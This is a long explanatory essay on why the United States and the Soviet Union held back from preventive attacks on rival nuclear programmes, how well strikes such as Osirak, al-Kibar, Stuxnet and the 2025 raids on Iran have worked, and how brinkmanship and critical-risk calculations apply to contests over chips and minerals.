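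Eisenhower decided against preventive war with the Soviet Union. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviets had a large thermonuclear force. Eisenhower told reporters that August that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, because a war that left cities in ruins would not prevent anything. In private he asked officers what they would do after a victory that left people starving and without a government from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Around the end of the year he approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war.

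### American plans against China's bomb

China was a much weaker opponent, and President Kennedy came closer to ordering an attack on it. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that the discussions of an attack went further than the mere talk Bundy described in 1988.

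In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air raids on nuclear sites and a tactical nuclear strike. In a covering note General Curtis LeMay, an air force commander who had favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union, called open force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and, even if it signed, might not keep its word. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

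Kennedy therefore sought Soviet cooperation. At one meeting William Foster, the head of Kennedy's arms control agency, raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese plants, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He was still trying to limit his quarrel with Mao, and said a China with the bomb would become more restrained.

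The next candidate was Taiwan, whose Nationalist government still hoped to retake the mainland. In September its security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, asked for American transport and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without losing their planes. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which he said had rested more on hope than realism. Even so, the two governments set up a group to study raids. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed considering nuclear weapons instead.

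Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned Kennedy's fears in a study of October 1963, arguing that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He reasoned that China would be most unlikely to use a bomb first unless it was under serious attack, because American forces could reach China but China could not reach the United States. He expected the main harm to be political, as neighbours grew more willing to accommodate Beijing.

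In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, this time on direct action against China's bomb programme. He examined an American air raid, a Nationalist air raid, attacks by agents inside China and an airdrop of about a hundred Nationalist saboteurs. A successful attack might have removed India's reason for building a bomb. But the United States might not know of every site, and China would probably rebuild within four or five years, underground and with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson preferred to keep covert action in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbour.

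On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and Johnson agreed the same day. They still wanted to sound out Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, that a Chinese bomb did not matter to either of their countries. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

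The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's analysis much credit. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked it and sent the president a summary, but Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president read either full study. They think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter. The president was also running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the fighting in Vietnam.

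American intelligence was wrong about how China was making the bomb. Analysts assumed that it would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and in August 1964 they predicted no test before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant running.

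### The Soviet threats of 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union sounded out the United States. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. Moscow moved more troops to the frontier and sought border talks, but Beijing refused to negotiate. In August Soviet forces destroyed a Chinese unit in Xinjiang, in the far west.

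A few days after that battle, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. Late that month the head of the CIA told journalists that Moscow had been asking foreign communist parties about a strike. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. In October China agreed to formal talks. Its leaders still feared a surprise attack, and many left Beijing before the Soviet delegation arrived.

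Michael Gerson, in a 2010 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that the nuclear threats worked. China ignored Soviet pressure for months and agreed to negotiate only after reports of a possible strike convinced its leaders that the danger was real. The timing and the leaders' flight from Beijing support his argument. But China also faced a large Soviet army that had just beaten its troops in Xinjiang, so the effect of the nuclear threat is hard to separate from that of the conventional one. Agreeing to talk was also a small concession. The talks did not settle the border, and the two countries did not sign their main border agreement until 1991.

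Moscow was not demanding that China give up its bomb. China tested two more nuclear devices that September, one of them a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons. The crisis is therefore some evidence that threatening nuclear plants can get a government to meet, but not that it can stop a programme.

It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders meant to attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear strike, while another senior officer warned of an endless war against a huge population. This is a single person's account, written years after the events.

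### Comparing the explanations

Fear of a long war is the explanation that best fits all three cases. American planners expected to lose western Europe for a time if they attacked the Soviet Union, and they worried about escalation in Asia if they attacked China. If Shevchenko is right, Soviet officers had the same worry about attacking China in 1969. In the bargaining model of preventive war, the expected damage from a long war is a high cost of fighting.

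Military weakness explains less. It was a strong reason for American restraint in the 1940s, when the United States had few bombs and had identified hardly any targets, but it cannot explain Eisenhower's decision. The Joint Chiefs believed that enough aircraft could severely damage China's programme, but a raid would have delayed it by only a few years.

Poor intelligence restrained the Americans in the 1940s because they did not know where the targets were or how fast the Soviet Union was progressing towards a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress might have set off a war. If so, better detection would have made war more likely, the opposite of what Debs and Monteiro found in their model. In 1964 officials knew that their information on China had gaps, and Robert Johnson cited those gaps as an argument against attacking.

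Moral objections appear most clearly in NSC-68, though mixed with a practical concern about allies. They also made preventive war hard to advocate in public, but they seem to have had little influence on Kennedy, who, according to Foster, mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants.

The belief that a nuclear rival could be deterred mattered most in the Chinese case. Robert Johnson argued that the coming shift in power was small, so there was little to prevent. American officials in the 1940s could not say the same of the Soviet Union, which already had the stronger army in Europe. It is much harder to judge whether China's own bombs deterred the Soviet Union in 1969, because China had so few and there were other strong reasons for caution.

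The attitude of the other superpower also mattered. The Americans thought an attack on China would be far safer with Soviet approval, but they could not get it. In 1969 the Soviet Union raised the possibility of an attack itself. Henry Kissinger later recalled that President Nixon had by then told his advisers that letting China be "smashed" was against American interests. In early September a senior American official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China grew into a major war.

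## Have attacks on nuclear programmes stopped them?

Several governments have carried out the kind of attack that the United States and the Soviet Union decided against. These attacks have usually delayed the target's programme by a few months to a few years. Only Syria's programme seems to have ended with the attack. Iraq continued its programme for ten years after Israel bombed its main reactor, and in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. Any estimate of the delay depends on how fast the programme would have advanced without an attack, and scholars have argued about that longest in the case of Iraq.

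### Heavy water in Norway

In the Second World War, German physicists wanted to use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons in an experimental reactor. They got it from the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. The Allies knew the plant well because a chemist who had helped design it escaped to Britain in 1941.

Stopping production still took several attempts. A British commando raid in November 1942 failed when the gliders crashed. The following February, Norwegian saboteurs blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had the plant running again within months. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back by a few more months, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Germany then tried to move its heavy water and equipment out of Norway,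 and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across a lake.

The Allied campaign slowed German reactor research but probably was not the reason Germany never built a bomb. German officials had concluded in 1942 that they could not build one in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small, though the Allies did not know this.

### Israel's raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, which was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

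Israel tried other methods first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the reactor cores before delivery, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq, according to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Israel had also suggested a joint attack to Iran in 1977, but Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Within days of the invasion, Iranian jets hit the reactor but did only minor damage.

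On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, took less than two minutes to destroy the reactor, which had not yet begun operating. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* notes that the bombers were so close to the limit of their range that they could not have fought off enemy aircraft. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis.

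Israel clearly hit what it aimed at. It is much less clear that the reactor could have given Iraq a bomb. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced, and they differ enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
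| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The most sophisticated bomb design needs at least five kilograms, and Iraq may not have been able to build one. A cruder bomb would have taken longer. The estimates also assume that Iraq evaded inspection. Even if it had, the US Congressional Research Service thought that producing enough material for a single warhead would have taken 10 to 30 years under the most likely circumstances.

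Iraq would have found it hard to evade inspection. Reiter says it would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one weapon. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors came every two to four weeks. The operation would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

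Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid in 1980 on the pretext that the building was unsafe, and it could have blacked out the cameras, citing air defence. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed with the fuel throughout, and that the reactor could not run without foreigners. His reply is convincing if France was willing to lose a rich customer, but the evidence for that is mixed. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which Iraq could in principle have used directly in a weapon. By the end of 1981 France was insisting that any future fuel be unsuitable for bombs.

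### Did the raid deny Iraq a bomb?

Israel claimed that bombing the reactor had set Iraq's nuclear programme back by at least a decade, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later put the delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier, and FlaglerLive quotes Bill Clinton calling the raid "a really good thing". They reason that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but might have had one if Israel had left the reactor alone. Tamsett argues more carefully that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought supply and engineering problems it could not overcome in time.

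Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak*. She agrees that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but finds that it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she says that Iraq never meant to make plutonium for a bomb in Osirak, but wanted to learn skills there that it could use if it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not watch.

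Her main evidence, from an article quoted by Media Matters, is that Iraq had no organisation, staff or funds dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons before June 1981, but three months after the raid had a secret programme with all three and a clear mandate from Saddam. Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are best treated as rough, because former Iraqi scientists contradict one another about the programme, and some have accused Khidhir Hamza, who provided much of the detail on it, of exaggerating his own part.

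Saddam's next steps also support her argument. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their plants.

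Saddam might have started a secret programme even without the raid. He was at war with Iran and feared an Israeli bomb, and according to Hamza he had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. The new programme had not produced a bomb by 1991. Reiter thinks Iraq would not have had one by then in any case, because its scientists still had not worked out how to detonate a bomb or make it small enough to deliver.

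Overall, the evidence seems to favour Braut-Hegghammer. The raid removed a poor source of plutonium that foreigners were watching, and Iraq replaced it with a much larger, unmonitored effort. The CIA's 1983 assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* was half right. It judged that Israel had caused a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions, whereas Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that the raid made those ambitions more serious.

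### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and was planning a thousand more. It then invaded Kuwait and, expecting a war, began what exportcontrols.info describes as a crash programme to make a weapon from its highly enriched reactor fuel. This included French fuel for the Osirak reactor that had survived the Israeli raid. Defenders of the raid could argue that Iraq might have received more of this fuel if the reactor had been working.

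American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in early 1991, including the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They heavily damaged some plants, but many bombs missed, and other plants survived because the Americans did not know about them. The target list included two nuclear sites when the air campaign began, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

Inspectors did more to end Iraq's nuclear programme than bombers had. The Security Council gave them unusual rights after Iraq's defeat, and over the next few years they uncovered and dismantled most of the programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks that despite the 1981 raid on Osirak, Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not made the mistake of invading Kuwait.

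The United States attacked twice more in the 1990s. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. In December 1998 it joined Britain in a four-day bombing campaign that hit only one site connected with nuclear work. By then little was left to bomb, but fear of an Iraqi weapon remained. The Washington Institute's *Still Not Bomb-Proof* (1996) accepted that the known plants were largely gone but warned that Iraq could still buy fissile material on the black market.

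In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of their case rested on aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the Energy Department believed the tubes were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main finding. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head reported that they had found no sign of a revived programme, and less than two weeks later the United States invaded.

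The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the programme, though it thought he hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions were gone. The United States had fought a preventive war against a programme that no longer existed, and the war killed nearly 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

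In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection makes a mistaken war of this kind less likely. But in 2003 the inspectors were right, and the United States went to war anyway. American officials distrusted the inspectors' findings, partly because Iraq had deceived inspectors through the 1980s. Jafar's advice to stay in the treaty and learn how to cheat had worked well at the time, but it later left his government unable to prove its innocence.

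Braut-Hegghammer is also sceptical about the value of delay. She wrote in an article republished by Iranian.com that once a state has struck, it can strike again, contain the target or change its regime. In Iraq, she says, further strikes between 1991 and 2003 were largely ineffectual, containment crumbled and regime change proved disastrous. Her judgement of containment seems too harsh. Support for sanctions was weakening by the late 1990s, but if the Iraq Survey Group was right, sanctions and inspections together had for twelve years kept Iraq from restarting its programme.

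### Syria's reactor

In 2007 Israel learned that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents had copied photographs of the building's interior from a Syrian official's computer. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that an attack without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

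Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor on 6 September 2007, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. It never rebuilt the plant, as far as outsiders know, and civil war broke out in 2011.

Syria is the best case for bombing because it had put its effort into one building and depended on a foreign supplier, so it could not easily start again. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study, argues that the strikes on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes for much longer than technical problems would have. This seems right for Syria, although the civil war makes it impossible to say how long the delay would otherwise have lasted. The study also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from both attacks and made their plants harder to hit.

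### Stuxnet

Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz partly underground. In about 2009 someone got the Stuxnet worm into the computers that controlled the centrifuges there, probably by memory stick, since the plant was not connected to the internet. The worm made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly until some broke, while it showed the operators normal readings. Its makers must have known the plant's equipment in great detail.

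After the sabotage, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. American officials told reporters that the attack had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Many outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium throughout 2010. Still, the attack killed nobody and did not start a war.

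The 2015 nuclear deal set Iran's programme back much more than Stuxnet had. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted a 3.67 percent limit on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In April 2021 an explosion cut off the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent for the first time. It may have wanted leverage in ongoing negotiations, but the timing suggests that sabotage can also speed a programme up.

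### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent used in bombs. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel said it had evidence of recent work on one. Iran and the United States had been negotiating since April, and another round of talks was due on 15 June.

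Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

President Trump said Iran's main nuclear sites were "obliterated", according to a Reuters analysis of 22 June 2025. In a preliminary assessment that the press obtained within days, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The director of the CIA replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

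The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). More than a year later, no inspector has been able to check Iran's stockpile of 440 kg of uranium, and the IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), an Israeli paper, lists Iran with Iraq and Syria as countries whose programmes Israel managed to "incapacitate". Nobody outside Iran can confirm this about Iran's programme while the uranium is unaccounted for.

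Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It told the IAEA about the new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In November 2026, however, the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

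Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, which partly explains why inspectors know so little about its nuclear programme, but the attacks made the problem much worse. Before the war, inspectors could still count the uranium. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the IAEA "acknowledged that the military attacks" had created an unprecedented situation.

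Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. Nuclear sites were among the places hit, according to an AFP report in Arab News. The American secretary of state justified the new war largely by citing Iran's missiles and drones, so the attack does not prove that the delay caused by the June strikes had already ended. But those strikes had plainly not removed the attackers' fears.

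In September 2026 inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr, but Iran gave them no access to its other facilities. The same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. In November Grossi proposed "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back, which he hoped would make a wider agreement easier. The United States, Britain, France and Germany took a harder line at the agency's board on 19 November, accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

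### What the statistics show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have made the main quantitative studies of these attacks. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences to stop a particular government they fear from getting a bomb. They found no evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

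Individual cases seem to conflict with the last finding. Fuhrmann's own chapter reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared a larger war. The conflict may be because the study combines considering an attack with launching one. A government that feels threatened enough will ask its generals for a plan whatever the likely consequences, and may weigh those consequences only when it has to decide whether to attack. There have also been too few attacks to separate the two stages statistically with much confidence.

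A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), examined how much 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targeted nuclear programmes. Wartime raids caused less delay, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important plants were. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. However, Kreps and Fuhrmann count only two peacetime raids, on Iraq and Syria, and experts still disagree about the effect of the Iraq raid, so the finding is weak evidence of how much a future raid would delay a programme.

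*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by the same two authors, applied their findings to Iran. It judged an attack less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. It also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have secret ones and had the skilled people to rebuild. Iran and Israel did fight directly in 2024, exchanging missile strikes in April and October, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites in 2025. This sequence fits the theory, but it also shows how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye*, which uses a newer dataset running to 2023, had already found attacks on nuclear programmes becoming more frequent.

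Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with very little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding isn't worthwhile. One that can already produce its own fissile material can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in doing so, so an attack may lead it to get the bomb sooner. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, but Syria fits the first case well. Iran is a test of the second, but the outcome there isn't known yet.

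If she is right, an attacker should strike early. Kreps and Fuhrmann likewise found that the raids that worked came well before any threat was imminent, when the claim to lawful self-defence is weakest. A state that waits until the weapon seems close, as in Bas and Coe's model, may find that the target has several plants, some under a mountain, and enough trained people to build more.

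## How does brinkmanship work in a contest over technology?

A government that expects an air raid to achieve little can still threaten one, or threaten to cripple a rival's industry. But carrying out a serious threat usually hurts the state that made it, so the rival may not believe the threat. In brinkmanship, a state instead threatens to raise the risk of a shared disaster, which is easier to believe than a threat to cause one. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons in 1962. Since 2022 the United States and China have done something similar with chips, minerals and tariffs, though the damage is slower and the two governments can stop it more easily.

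### A threat that leaves something to chance

In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) describes a threat as a simple game. The victim chooses to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses to accept the result or punish the victim. Punishment usually harms the threatener too, so threats start out somewhat implausible.

Nuclear threats are the hardest to believe. An American president who threatened nuclear war over West Berlin was threatening a war that would also destroy American cities. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". Opponents only have to believe that a government might take steps that could lead to disaster through an accident, a panicking officer or a misread signal, even if they doubt it would choose disaster.

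Schelling later compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, an image that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. Each wants the other to give way in an argument. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and the one who minds the danger more will probably give in first.

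Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". A government sets the probability of disaster in advance and gives up its power to decide whether the disaster happens. They add that a government should use the smallest threat that will work, since any threat may fail or be carried out by mistake. If the only threat available is enormous, a small chance of carrying it out can serve as a smaller threat.

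### How much risk a government will run

Suppose a government values winning a dispute at 10, yielding at 0 and disaster at −100. If it stands firm, disaster follows with probability *r*, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r*, or 10 − 110*r*. This is better than yielding as long as *r* is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. In general, the largest risk worth running is

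(winning − yielding) / (winning − disaster)

Game theorists call this the critical risk. The table shows how it changes with the values.

| Winning | Yielding | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −100 | 9% |
| 100 | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| 100 | −50 | −100 | 75% |
| 100 | −100 | −100 | 100% |

In the second row, the government expects to gain ten times as much from winning, and it will accept an even chance of disaster. In the lower rows, the government also expects to suffer if it yields. If it thinks yielding would be as bad as the disaster, it has no reason to back down at any level of risk.

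Crises are more dangerous when a government believes that a technology will bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The loser of most disputes can try again, but a government with this belief may expect no second chance. It therefore sees winning as worth far more than usual and yielding as far worse. Because the belief creates the risk, the risk is just as great if the technology turns out to be ordinary.

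The danger is greatest when both sides hold the belief. If only one does, the other has a low critical risk and should drop out early. Two governments in the second row could keep escalating long after two in the first row would have settled.

The formula gives an upper limit on the critical risk, because it assumes that the other side always yields if disaster doesn't strike. Suppose instead that there is only an even chance that the other side will yield, and that the government will have to yield if the other side doesn't. With the values in the first row, the critical risk then falls from 9 percent to about 5 percent.

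A crisis usually has several rounds, and a government deciding on the next step cannot undo the risks it has already run. If it thinks each time that one more step with a 5 percent risk will be enough, and is wrong four times, it will have taken five steps and run a total risk of about 23 percent, which it would never have agreed to at the start.

This account mostly leaves out military strength. Powell (2015) adds it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* by assuming that a challenger that sends more forces is more likely to win a limited fight but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. In his model, the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

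A more basic objection is that big wars may not start by accident. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has long doubted that they do, and has argued that governments in July 1914 did not simply lose control of events. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of accidental war. If that possibility is tiny, states near the brink are in little danger, and moving closer shouldn't frighten anyone who knows this. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that the possibility is real but doesn't show how large it is.

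### Missiles in Cuba

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of which could reach Washington. American spy planes photographed the sites in mid-October. Soviet officers expected to finish by mid-November. According to Dixit and colleagues, Khrushchev planned to demand a settlement over Berlin after that. President Kennedy therefore had a few weeks to act before the weapons were fully in place.

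Kennedy's Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would change the military balance substantially, while his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they would change it "not at all". Kennedy worried about Berlin, and about how many more weapons might follow if he ignored the first ones.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a massive air strike. Kennedy chose a naval quarantine, which was less likely to start a war and left the next dangerous decision to Khrushchev. But the quarantine could only keep new missiles out of Cuba. Kennedy had set no deadline for removing the missiles already there, so Soviet crews could keep working on them while the diplomats talked. By Saturday 27 October, his officials were preparing air strikes for early the following week.

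That same day a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Khrushchev. Schelling's theory relies on events of this kind, and this one could have led Kennedy to retaliate. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. If yielding is worth 0 and war −100, a government should accept a one-in-three risk of war only if winning is worth at least 50. Either Kennedy cared about the outcome that much, or the risk had grown beyond what he would have chosen at the outset. He didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided, before he announced the quarantine, not to let the dispute lead to war.

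### How often such threats succeed

The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous success of a compellent threat, but most such threats fail. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, collected 210 compellent threats of force from 1918 to 2001 and found that the targets gave in about 41 percent of the time. His collection probably misses threats that worked quietly, so the true rate may be higher.

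Nuclear weapons don't clearly make threats more successful. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used a stricter test of success, which excluded cases where the threatener had to use serious force. By this test, threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and threats from other states about 32 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking something from a rival, because they can't seize territory and using them would have severe consequences for the user.

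Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in the same journal issue. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons usually did better. The state with the larger arsenal should suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a bigger risk. If disaster is worth −50 instead of −100 in the formula, the first row's critical risk rises from 9 to 17 percent.

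Kroenig includes states that were trying to defend what they had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change, which are closer to a state's attempt to stop a rival's programme. But nuclear states made only a few dozen of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, so the gap between 20 and 32 percent is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less likely to succeed. It is better evidence that the weapons offer no large advantage.

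Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* starts from the premise that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. A demand to give up an important technology is very large. Sechser has also argued that strong states face a particular problem, because their targets expect that yielding will bring further demands.

Economic threats don't have a much better record. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues studied 204 cases of economic sanctions and judged about a third at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. Both counts may understate how often threats work, since a target that intends to give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions begin.

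### Chokepoints and CoCom

A chokepoint is a stage of production that one state or a few friendly states control and that others can't quickly replace. Advanced chip production has several. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American law applies to some of these foreign companies because their products depend on American technology.

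China's strongest chokepoints are in minerals. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors and missiles. It also produces 99 percent of primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

A government can use a chokepoint for denial, which means keeping a rival weaker for as long as possible, or as a threat, offering to restore supplies if the rival concedes something. These uses conflict because the rival has no reason to concede unless the government is willing to resume sales, and resuming sales ends the denial.

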